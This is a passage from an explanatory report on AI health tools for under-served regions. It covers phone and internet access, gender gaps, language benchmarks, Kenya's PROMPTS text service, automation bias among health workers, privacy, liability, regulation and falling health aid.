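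Officials may also use up the saved time by asking for more data. Governments and donors have been asking clinics for more and more of it, and if AI makes a form quick to fill in, they have less reason to keep it short. This is a guess, but the growth of registers before AI makes it a reasonable one.

Health ministries can also save time by requiring less paperwork. Staff told Siyam and colleagues that they fill in about six boxes a minute. At that rate, a duplicate register with 25 boxes takes about four minutes per patient, or two and a half after allowing for staff overestimating the time. Abolishing that register would save a nurse about as much time per patient as the scribe did in the simulation.

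## Do the tools reach the people who need them?

AI software in a clinic has to reach only the staff, while a chatbot for the public has to reach each patient separately. Each user needs a phone, a charged battery, a signal and money for data. The chatbot has to work in a language they can read or speak, and they have to trust it enough to ask a question. They also have to be able to do what it recommends.

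### How the losses multiply

The shares in this table are invented.

| Step | Share of the remaining people who get past it | People left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a phone | 80% | 80 |
| Can get online (data, signal and power) | 60% | 48 |
| Can use one of the chatbot's languages | 70% | 34 |
| Trusts the chatbot enough to ask | 50% | 17 |
| Can act on the advice | 60% | 10 |

At least half of the people get past every step, yet only ten of the 100 reach the end.

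Each share covers only the people who passed the previous step, because disadvantages tend to overlap. If people without phones are less likely to be able to read, literacy will be higher among phone owners than in the whole population. Multiplying shares of the whole population would then count some excluded people twice and underestimate reach.

Either raising trust from 50% to 75% or raising internet access from 60% to 90% would increase the final number from 10 to 15. Giving the model more medical knowledge would not change the number unless the model also worked in another language or people trusted it more.

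### Phones, prices and signals

About 76% of the world's people use the internet, according to the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten or over own a phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries.

In poor countries, rural people are much less likely than city dwellers to be online. ITU (2025) estimated that only 14% of rural people in low-income countries used the internet, about a third of the urban rate. City dwellers were 2.6 times as likely as rural people to be online in Africa, but only 1.1 times as likely in Europe, according to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025). ITU revises its estimates every year, so comparing editions can mislead. Its figure for urban internet use worldwide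 fell from 85% in 2025 to 82% in 2026, probably because of a revision rather than because city dwellers went offline.

In remote parts of Europe, lack of internet access is rarely the main obstacle to using a chatbot. Age may matter more. Worldwide, people aged 75 and over are the least connected, and they are among those who need the most care.

More than 90% of the 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet live within range of a mobile broadband network, according to GSMA (2026), an association of mobile phone companies. In Africa, networks cover 92% of the population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026).

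The biggest barrier in the countries GSMA surveyed was the price of a phone, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest type of phone with internet access cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of their average monthly income. In sub-Saharan Africa it cost 76%, or about 23 days' income.

Phones are becoming more expensive partly because of AI. Data centres and phones both need memory chips, and demand from data centres has pushed up the price. Memory cost more than twice as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 its price had risen by another 80–90%, to at least 3.6 times what it had been less than a year before. GSMA's director general told the news agency AFP that many manufacturers have also cut back on cheap phones (*AI driven chip shortage slowing efforts to get world online*,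 The Standard). GSMA's members would profit from more customers, so it has a reason to stress the price of handsets. But higher memory prices affect cheap phones most, because sellers have little profit margin to absorb them.

Users also have to pay for data. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1% of average national income per person, according to ITU, compared with an international target of 2%. Someone who lives on half the average income would spend about 12% of their income on the same package. Text chats use little data, so a person who can afford only a small package may still be able to use a chatbot, but video lessons and voice calls would use up the package faster.

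### Women and mobile internet

Many health tools for the public are meant for pregnant women and mothers, who are less likely than men to have the phone these tools require. The table uses figures for adults in 2025 from GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026). The last column shows how much less likely women are than men to use mobile internet.

| Region | Women who own a phone | Women who use mobile internet | Gender gap in mobile internet use |
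|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 72% | 35% | 26% |
| South Asia | 76% | 51% | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 81% | 56% | 15% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 85% | 77% | 1% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 94% | 87% | 4% |

Based on the figures for sub-Saharan Africa, about 47% of men there use mobile internet. The gap between men and women is 34% in rural areas and 21% in urban ones, according to GSMA data reported by ITWeb, a South African technology news site. Across low- and middle-income countries, rural adults are 25% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet, according to Financial Nigeria's *New GSMA report identifies gaps in rural connectivity gap* (2026).

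The share of women in South Asia who use mobile internet tripled from 17% in 2017 to 51% in 2025. In sub-Saharan Africa it rose from 23% to 35%, but because the population also grew, the number of women who do not use mobile internet increased from 211 million to 226 million.

These figures can replace the first two steps of the invented example. Out of 100 women in sub-Saharan Africa, 72 own a phone and 35 are online. If the other three shares stay the same, about seven of them can act on a chatbot's advice. This is a regional average, so the number would be lower in a typical village.

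Some women without a phone can use a chatbot on a borrowed one, and phone ownership figures don't count them. But a woman who uses her husband's phone may not want to ask the chatbot about contraception or violence at home.

### A chatbot in Chinese mountain villages

Even people with a smartphone and a data package may have a connection too weak for a long conversation. Li and colleagues found this when they tested P&P Care, the Chinese chatbot whose short lessons improved how people used it. They tried it with 50 patients in ten provinces outside Beijing, and in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of ten people completed a consultation.

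The engineers then arranged the service's servers in tiers, stored some content on the phone so that parts of the chatbot worked offline, made the software adapt to delays, and reduced how much data it sent. In later tests, 98.43% of consultations were completed. But these were ablation tests, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, so the figure doesn't show that the changes solved the problem in the villages. The first figure is also uncertain, because four completions among only ten people are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

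The randomised trial that followed is better evidence that the changes helped. Of the 2,202 people who joined, 31 left because of network problems, and the share was similar in rural (1.66%) and urban areas (1.03%). The trial covered a wide range of places, so these figures can't show how well the chatbot worked in the worst-connected villages. Still, the developers found the problem only because they tested the chatbot in the mountains.

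### Languages with little training data

LLMs learn mostly from text in a few languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that English sources made up over 92% of the training text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text and few software tools, even if millions of people speak it.

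Yang and colleagues built GlobMed, a medical dataset in 20 languages, seven of them low-resource. They took questions from existing datasets, had an LLM translate them using a medical dictionary, and asked medical experts who knew each language to check samples. They then tested 56 LLMs in 12 of the languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

The most accurate model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, answered 77.25% of the questions correctly across the languages. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 77.22%, and GPT-5, set to do as little reasoning as possible, scored 75.98%. Nearly every model did markedly worse in the four African languages than in the questions' original language.

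An average across languages can hide a gap like this. Suppose a model scores 85% in each of the eight widely used languages and 60% in each of the four African ones. Its average is 77%, but a Wolof speaker gets a wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a French speaker.

Yang and colleagues' test probably mixes poor translation with the models' poor grasp of a language. If the Wolof translation of a question is clumsy, a model may get it wrong even though it would understand a native speaker. On the other hand, most of the questions came from exams or research datasets and were carefully worded, whereas a worried father may mix two languages and misspell words in both. The researchers also tried 30 open-ended health questions in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and again found gaps, but that is too few questions to measure the gaps precisely.

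The models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models would probably score higher. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 74.74%, already only 2.5 percentage points below the leader. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (2026) reports that some companies block users in certain countries or require a payment card. A hospital or health ministry can run an open-weight model itself and offer it to the people they exclude, although it has to pay the high setup cost.

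Yang and colleagues trained a set of models small enough to run on modest computers. Training on GlobMed raised the models' average scores by nearly 40%, and the largest improvement in low-resource languages was more than threefold.

The Rwandan test described earlier also suggests that the gap is closing in some languages, because the quality of good LLMs' answers was only slightly lower in Kinyarwanda. But linguists had corrected the transcripts used in that test. A chatbot for people who can't read must also understand speech, so a good score on written questions does not show that it would work for them.

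### Correct answers that people cannot use

An AI tool can answer in the user's language and still give an unsuitable answer. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) collected over 14,000 questions in Nepali from 9,035 people across all seven provinces of Nepal, about a fifth of whom were female community health volunteers. The questions covered topics such as menstruation and contraception, which many people find hard to raise with a health worker.

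One version of the chatbot used GPT-3.5 alone, and the other also searched 22 Nepali booklets, leaflets and training manuals before it answered. Experts in reproductive health checked each answer and called it "proper" only if it was accurate, complete, suited to Nepali culture, up to date and not too long, and raised no concerns about safety, offence or privacy. Just 35.1% of the answers met all these criteria.

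The standard was so strict that a correct answer could fail for being too long, so the result doesn't mean that 65% of the answers were wrong. The two versions were about equally accurate but differed in how usable and safe their answers were. Giving a model local documents may therefore change the quality of its advice in ways that a test of accuracy alone would not measure.

The study is also old by AI standards, since people used the chatbot between October 2023 and February 2024. At that time, none of the nine small open-weight models the researchers tried could match GPT-3.5 in Nepali, and some produced nonsense. Newer models are likely to write much better Nepali, but that alone would not stop a chatbot from recommending a contraceptive that isn't sold in Nepal, which was one of the mistakes the experts had to look for.

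Developers can try to solve this by training a model on local questions and answers. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), from the Nigerian organisation HelpMum, did so with two versions of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta. Two Nigerian doctors rated answers to 100 questions on maternal health and 100 on vaccination, without knowing which model had written each answer.

The maternal health version scored 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for the original model, and had half as many critical problems. The vaccination version did 5.2% worse than the original, with nearly three times as many critical problems and five times as many safety concerns. Doctors had prepared about a third of the maternal health model's training material, while GPT-4o had generated 89% of the vaccination model's from web pages. Ajibade and colleagues blame poor data for the decline, but the vaccination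 model also had only a quarter as much material, so the study can't show whether quality or quantity was responsible. Both raters co-wrote the paper, but since one of their own models did badly, there is little sign that they favoured their own work.

### PROMPTS, a service for basic phones

Developers can also avoid some of the losses by requiring less of the user. PROMPTS, a service run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health in Kenya, works by text message on any mobile phone. Users do not need the internet, and the messages are free.

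The service began by accident, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). Jacaranda set up automatic texts to remind pregnant women of their appointments, and the women began to reply with questions. Some asked whether they could eat avocados, others whether swelling or headaches were normal. Nurses answered each one by hand at first. Jacaranda received fewer than 100 questions a day when Jay Patel, now its director of technology, joined, and it now receives 15,000.

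A woman sends a message in English, Swahili or Sheng, a mixture of the two that is popular in Nairobi. The software works out what she is asking and how urgent it is. AI helps to answer questions that seem routine, but the software sends any that may be urgent straight to a separate queue for nurses, without an AI reply. A nurse can then read the woman's earlier questions and telephone her.

The software flags about 7% of messages as urgent, which would be about 1,050 of the 15,000 daily questions. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to cover day and night. If all 18 worked an eight-hour shift every day, each would have an urgent message about every eight minutes, and the nurses also check the quality of other answers. The service depends on the sorting because 18 people could not answer 15,000 questions a day. But the 7% figure doesn't measure how many urgent messages the software misses.

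PROMPTS serves patients at public clinics in 24 of Kenya's 47 counties, and Jacaranda has built versions for parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania. It has added the languages Twi and Hausa and changed the content. Patel said people in Kenya would laugh at nutrition advice written for Nigeria.

By the same calculation, a service of this kind might allow about 15 in 100 women in sub-Saharan Africa to act on its advice, compared with seven for an internet chatbot. A woman needs to own a phone but does not need to be online, so 72 of 100 get past the first two steps instead of 35. The other shares, which are invented, stay the same. The real gain would probably be smaller, because women with basic phones may be less able to read a text message than women with smartphones. Women also have to hear about the service, which is harder for those who never go to a clinic.

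Supporters of PROMPTS describe several women it has helped. Lisa Mushega of HENNET, a coalition of Kenyan health organisations, told NPR about a mother who wrote in because her newborn seemed ill. The service told her to go to the nearest health facility, where the baby turned out to have jaundice. Mushega has also met women who used the service to recognise signs of pre-eclampsia. Almost a third of the roughly 6,000 deaths from pregnancy and childbirth in Kenya each year are thought to involve delays in seeking care, so faster advice could plausibly save lives.

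These stories can't show how often that happens. Jacaranda belongs to Mushega's coalition, and a mother who takes the trouble to text about her baby might have gone to the clinic anyway. To measure the benefit, a trial would have to count every woman registered at the clinics, including those who never sent a message.

Smisha Agarwal, who studies digital health at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions. A woman who starts bleeding at two in the morning can text a nurse, but she still needs transport and an open hospital. Agarwal also sees "a fundamental change in power", because mothers choose the subject instead of receiving whatever messages the health authorities choose to send. Jacaranda passes some of what it learns to clinics, for example that many mothers reported having their blood pressure checked but few reported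 a breast examination.

### What user totals leave out

An estimated 700,000 people use PROMPTS each year. A figure like this shows demand, but not whether the poorest women are among the users.

Suppose a country has ten million adults, and a health chatbot has one million users, of whom 40,000 are in the poorest fifth of adults. It reaches 2% of the poorest fifth and 12% of everyone else. A year later it has two million users, including 60,000 of the poorest. The company can truthfully announce that its users have doubled, but the chatbot still reaches only 3% of the people most likely to lack a doctor. It now reaches about 24% of everyone else, so the gap has widened.

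Message counts can mislead even more. If PROMPTS receives 15,000 questions a day from 700,000 people a year, the average user sends about eight a year, but some women may send 50 and many may send only one. A question also counts the same whether the woman couldn't read the answer or her baby reached hospital in time.

National surveys avoid some of these problems because they include people who do not use the tools. In 2024, about 17% of American adults said they used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information, according to a survey cited by Ajibade and colleagues. Only about 29% said they would trust health information from a chatbot. The figures come from a rich country in a year when chatbots were much less common than now, so we can't use them to estimate the "trust" step for a village in Kenya or a small city in China. They also don't show whether the Americans who used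 chatbots had trouble seeing a doctor or simply liked new technology.

The studies from Nepal and China show that people outside big cities can use a chatbot when someone invites and helps them, but not how many would find one and use it on their own. In Nepal, field staff brought people to the chatbot through schools, mothers' groups and community meetings, gave them some phone credit, and helped those who had difficulty. Nobody dropped out, and most participants owned the device they used. In China, most of the people Li and colleagues recruited for their trial were rural. In Rwanda, Babyl's oldest patients could not register without an agent.

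A health ministry could find out whether the tools reach the people who need them by asking a random sample of households, including those without phones, where they sought help the last time someone was ill. If it recorded income, sex, age and distance to a clinic, it could compare use of the tools among the poorest rural women with use among everyone else. The survey should also ask whether people followed the advice and got the care they needed, since without those questions it would measure only the first four steps.

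Some people will remain unable to use a tool on their own phone. A community health worker can bring the tool to them, as workers with tablets did in Lesotho. In Rwanda, where a team of four workers looks after about 60 households, four phones could in principle serve all of them, including those who own no phone and cannot read. How many people the tool reaches would then depend on how often the workers visit and whether they have the time and training to use it.

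## What happens when the tool is wrong and no doctor is near?

Community health workers can bring an AI tool to families without phones, but these families are often the least able to recover from its mistakes. A mother in a city who gets bad advice about a feverish child can phone a nurse or take him to hospital when he gets worse. If she lives in a hill village a day's walk from the nearest clinic, she may have nobody else to ask, and when she realises the advice was wrong, her sick child still has to make that journey before he can be treated.

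Mistakes are also harder to discover where no doctor is near. Researchers learned of the two deaths at Penda's clinics in Nairobi from safety reports. If a child dies at home after a chatbot recommends rest and fluids, the company sees only that the conversation stopped. The family may not connect the death with the advice, so nobody corrects the tool. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a model that is accurate on average can miss referrals or leave out important information.

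### A child with a fever

Suppose a two-year-old has a fever and a cough. If the tool suggests a cold when he has pneumonia, this false reassurance leads his parents to keep him at home while the infection gets worse. If it suggests pneumonia when he has a cold, his mother may walk a day each way to get care and lose two days' work, or she may buy antibiotics he doesn't need from a shopkeeper. After two false alarms like this, she may ignore a third warning that is correct.

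As with the threshold for tuberculosis software, a more cautious tool gives less false reassurance but raises more false alarms. In an invented example, 1,000 children have a fever and 50 of them have pneumonia. A less cautious tool sends 30 of the 50 to the clinic, along with 100 of the other 950. A more cautious tool sends 45 of the 50 and 400 of the others. Every family follows the advice. Of the children with pneumonia, 20% die without an antibiotic and 4% die with one.

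| How often the clinic has the antibiotic | Deaths with the relaxed tool | Deaths with the cautious tool | Extra needless journeys per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5.2 | 2.8 | 125 |
| Half the time | 7.6 | 6.4 | 250 |
| Never | 10 | 10 | 300 journeys, no deaths prevented |

Many parents would accept 125 wasted journeys to save one child if the clinic always had the drug. But even a perfect diagnosis won't save a child if the drug is out of stock, which is a realistic problem given Uganda's drug shortages. A lack of oxygen at the hospital can also make the diagnosis useless.

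The right level of caution depends on which clinic is open and what it has in stock, and an LLM doesn't have this information unless somebody provides it. Distance increases the harm from both too much caution and too little, so developers can't make a tool safe for remote places just by making it more cautious.

### When people follow wrong advice

A tool's error harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It can also lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that a heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and all three are common in an understaffed clinic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions.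 They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had 20 hours of training in how to use AI and judge its output. The physicians worked through six vignettes and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six vignettes.

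Physicians who saw the model's unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of the six cases. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

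The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. GPT-4o would also rarely be wrong as often as half the time. Fewer errors would make the average loss smaller, but physicians might also be less alert to the errors that remained.

People without medical training seem more vulnerable to wrong AI advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 images, of which the AI classified ten correctly. When an LLM explained the AI's answer, correct advice raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1.

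These people still did better with the AI overall, because it was usually right. If a weaker model had the same two effects, its advice would do more harm than good when it was right less than about 61% of the time. A tool that works well in English could fall below that level in a language it handles badly.

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the 153 primary care physicians resisted wrong advice much better, although their task was different and harder. Medical students who did the same task as the physicians deferred to wrong advice more often than the physicians did. A doctor can compare an explanation with what she already knows, whereas a beginner may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

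### Health workers in Rajasthan

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for community health workers. In rural Rajasthan, India, researchers showed 61 of these workers, known as ASHAs, pictures of WhatsApp conversations with a chatbot and asked whether they would follow its advice. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the ASHAs accepted 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth, they accepted 61.7% of the wrong answers.

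Wadhwa and colleagues wrote the same chatbot advice in four voices, from a plain robot to the state health department, and the choice of voice made a large difference.

| Voice of the chatbot | Correct advice accepted, routine questions | Wrong advice accepted, routine questions | Wrong advice accepted, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robot | 81.8% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| What most local ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 80.0% |
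| A story about a fellow ASHA | 75.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 7.1% |

The ASHAs liked the fellow ASHA's story best and the official voice least. The chatbot falsely claimed that a child who misses a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. One ASHA had never heard this, but she accepted it because another ASHA had supposedly given the same advice, and she assumed the rules had changed. Others said the official voice made them slow down and compare the answer with their training.

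Each percentage in the table comes from only about 15 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the friendly and official voices is too large to dismiss. The gap may not last, since ASHAs could get used to an official voice and stop checking its advice. It may also depend on their training, because a worker who uses an LLM for an illness her training never covered has nothing to check the advice against, whatever its tone.

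Automation bias doesn't affect every decision. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors' notes were similar with and without the chatbot's help, which gave no sign that they copied its assessments. In Kenya, clinical officers more often made mistakes by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Both groups were trained clinicians, though. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites an earlier study in which ASHAs, India's community health workers, often thought AI could not make mistakes.

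### Tools that guess

A health worker is more likely to seek help if the tool answers "I don't know" instead of guessing. Leading models differ greatly in how often they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

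These rates cover only the questions a model couldn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining 20, it gives about 12 wrong answers and declines to answer eight times. If the second guesses on 4%, it gives about one wrong answer and declines 19 times. Both give the same number of correct answers, but the second is much safer for someone who can't check them. The test measured factual knowledge, so it can't show how often these models would guess when a health worker gives an incomplete description of a sick child. A ministry could run a similar test with local cases before choosing a model.

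### Loss of skill

Health workers who rely on AI might also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study had no control group, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

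A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The rates before and after AI use did not differ significantly after adjustment. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

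The Norwegian result doesn't rule out some loss of skill. The less experienced doctors had almost two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide such a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

Both studies apply only loosely to community health workers, who don't have a specialist's skills to lose. They might instead fail to learn, or forget simpler skills such as counting a child's breaths. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with the AI but kept no clear benefit after they lost it. Penda's clinicians, by contrast, triggered fewer alerts over time, which suggests that a tool that comments on people's own decisions may teach them something. Basic skills matter more in a village than in a Norwegian hospital because power cuts, lost signals and bankrupt suppliers can leave the worker without the tool.

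### Private questions on shared phones

Users can be harmed even when the advice is right, if someone else sees or hears the exchange. A woman who borrows her husband's phone to ask about contraception may leave the question in the chat history, or the reply may arrive after she has given the phone back. Spoken answers help people who can't read, but others in the house can hear them. A family may throw out an unmarried girl who is pregnant, and a husband may beat a wife who asks about HIV. In Uganda, a 2023 law punishes same-sex relations with life in prison, so a question about sexual health could be used as evidence.

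A friendly chatbot may encourage people to reveal more. The ASHAs in Rajasthan said they could ask the peer-like chatbot about menstruation, discharge and family planning without feeling judged. That is a benefit, but it also means the most sensitive questions end up on the phone.

Data protection law solves only part of the problem. Kenya's Data Protection Act (2019) treats health status and sexual orientation as sensitive data, which limits what organisations may do with it, but the act does little to stop a relative from picking up the phone and reading it.

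A service can reduce this risk by asking whether the phone is shared, keeping notifications vague and erasing conversations. But erasing everything would destroy the evidence of bad advice. The service could instead delete the conversation only from the phone and keep a copy on its computers under a code number. Users would then have to trust the service not to give the copy to the police. Patients could also use a community health worker's phone instead of the family's, but they would have to confide in the worker, who is a neighbour.

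### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose a health worker follows a tool's advice to treat a child at home for a cold, and the child dies of pneumonia. The developer can argue that the tool only gave advice and the worker made the decision. The worker can reply that the health ministry gave her the tool and told her to use it. The ministry or clinic can point out that the developer tested the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes responsibility for such software as spread across the developer, the organisation that introduces it and the user.

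The community health worker is the easiest to blame, because she is present and the family knows her. Supervisors may blame her for following the tool when it was wrong or for ignoring it when it was right. Many of these workers are volunteers with no insurance or lawyer. *Legal and regulatory pathways for telehealth and artificial intelligence in rural health* (Lamem, Alif and colleagues, 2026) warns that unclear liability can discourage health workers from adopting remote care at all.

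If the mother used a general chatbot at home, there is no worker or clinic to hold responsible. She would have to bring a claim against a company that may be in another country and prove that its advice caused the death, so the company is unlikely to be held responsible either.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes paying injured patients without requiring them to prove who was at fault. Its argument rests partly on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which training and design can reduce but not reliably remove. If people predictably defer, it is unfair to treat the worker as though she had decided alone. A compensation fund would help families who know that something went wrong, but it needs funding. It also gives developers little reason to improve their tools unless developers whose tools make more errors pay more.

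### Medical devices and general chatbots

The evidence a developer must provide depends largely on whether the law treats its product as a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, and an outside body must usually assess such software before it goes on sale. India has applied its device rules to software since 2020 and also considers the maker's intent. A company that sells software to detect tuberculosis on X-rays clearly intends it for diagnosis.

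The maker of a general chatbot usually presents it as a source of information and advises users to see a doctor, which tends to keep it outside these rules. A mother can still ask it whether her child has pneumonia. The chatbot may not need approval even if nobody has measured its errors in her language, although a tool that answers only one question, with a known error rate, does need it.

US device rules also depend on who will use the software. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some decision support if health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients or software that analyses medical images. It relies on professionals to notice bad advice, but many of the physicians in Pakistan missed the errors even though they had been trained to spot them. A community health worker may have no way to check the advice.

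WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include LLMs that can also handle images, would close part of this gap. It recommends that governments appoint a regulator to assess models meant for health care, and that they require independent audits of widely used models after release. But the guidance isn't binding, and a small health ministry would struggle to audit a model that a foreign company can change at any time.

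### Rules for places with no alternative

Strict rules can do harm too. If a regulator keeps a tool out of a district until large trials show it is safe, families there still have to rely on a neighbour's opinion and a shopkeeper's tablets, which nobody has tested either. Lamem and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could widen the gap between people who have digital care and people who don't. But Mona Elbabary, a WHO epidemiologist, warned in BMJ Future Health's *The epidemiologist teaching healthcare professionals to question AI* (2026) that tools trained on data from rich countries may give confident but unsuitable advice, harming people who already have the least.

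A regulator could take both concerns seriously by basing the standard of proof on what people would do without the tool. A tool for villages with no clinic within reach would need much less evidence than one that might persuade people to stay away from a good clinic. The regulator could first allow a tool in a few districts, require the developer to report harm, and protect workers who use it as instructed.

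Some safeguards are easy to add. The software can include a few fixed rules that the LLM cannot override, such as urgent referral for any child who has convulsions or cannot drink. It can also prompt the worker for her own assessment before it shows its advice, a remedy Zewe describes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Xu and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's answer first did worse when it was wrong.

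*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues that patients should get a plain account, in their own language, of what an AI system found and why. Patients have a good claim to this, but Xu and colleagues' results show that a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The explanation would be safer if it included signs that parents can check themselves. For example, the tool could advise them to take the child to the clinic if the child takes 40 or more breaths a minute.

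Other safeguards give health workers a person to ask when the tool's answer is uncertain. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for ASHAs that involves nurse-midwives in answering questions, and also recommends showing new users examples of its likely mistakes. On Ethiopia's advice line, health workers speak to a supervisor rather than to the AI.

Somebody also has to find out what happened to the patients. Suppose a tool advises home care for 100,000 children a year and one in 1,000 dies. If nurses phone a random 5% of the families a few days later, they will make 5,000 calls and hear of about five deaths, enough to begin looking for a pattern in the advice. At 20 calls a day, the calls would take one nurse about a year of full-time work. Community health workers would have to visit the families who have no phone.

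## Do communities become less dependent on outside support?

Safety checks, repairs and drugs cost money, and many under-served regions get part of that money from abroad. Supporters hope AI will make these regions more self-reliant.

A community can rely on outsiders for money, skilled staff, technology, and decisions about which health problems come first. Suppose an American grant pays the nurse at a hill clinic, and a foreign charity sends a doctor twice a year to train her. An AI tool might answer enough of her questions that the doctor no longer needs to come. But the tool would run in an overseas data centre, and the grant would still pay for everything. The donor would also still want the clinic to look for tuberculosis, although the villagers worry more about snakebites. The clinic would depend less on foreign staff, more on foreign technology, and as much as before on foreign money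 and decisions.

### Falling health aid

The Gates Foundation's Goalkeepers report gave an early estimate that global health aid fell by 26.9% in 2025 (IT-Online, 2025). Newer figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, show a smaller fall of 12% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). The two falls leave aid about 16% below its 2024 level.

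OECD (2026) projects a steeper drop of 29–46% ($5–8 billion) between 2024 and 2026, but counts only bilateral aid, excluding donors' general contributions to international organisations. It expects health aid to Uganda to fall by 53.5%, and lists Malawi, Mozambique and Lesotho among other countries that rely heavily on outside money.

Governments have tried to fill the gap. Think Global Health reports that 49 of 54 African countries have raised health spending. In low-income countries, government health spending per person grew by an average of 8% a year from 2024 to 2026, yet total spending per person fell by 3% a year. In a hypothetical country where the government spends $10 per person and donors spend $15, an 8% increase by the government adds 80 cents, while a 16% cut by donors removes $2.40.

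AI would reduce dependence on foreign money only if it made care cheap enough for local budgets to cover or helped a country raise more money of its own. A fall in donors' share of health spending doesn't prove that either has happened, because the share also falls when donors leave and clinics close for lack of grants.

### Horizon1000 and the Gates Foundation's pledge

The best-known AI programme for African clinics is funded and supplied from abroad. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and nearby communities by 2028 (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Their $50 million commitment includes technology and technical support as well as funding (Lichtenberg, 2026, in *Fortune*), so a clinic couldn't spend all of its average $50,000 share on other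 needs, such as a nurse or a solar panel.

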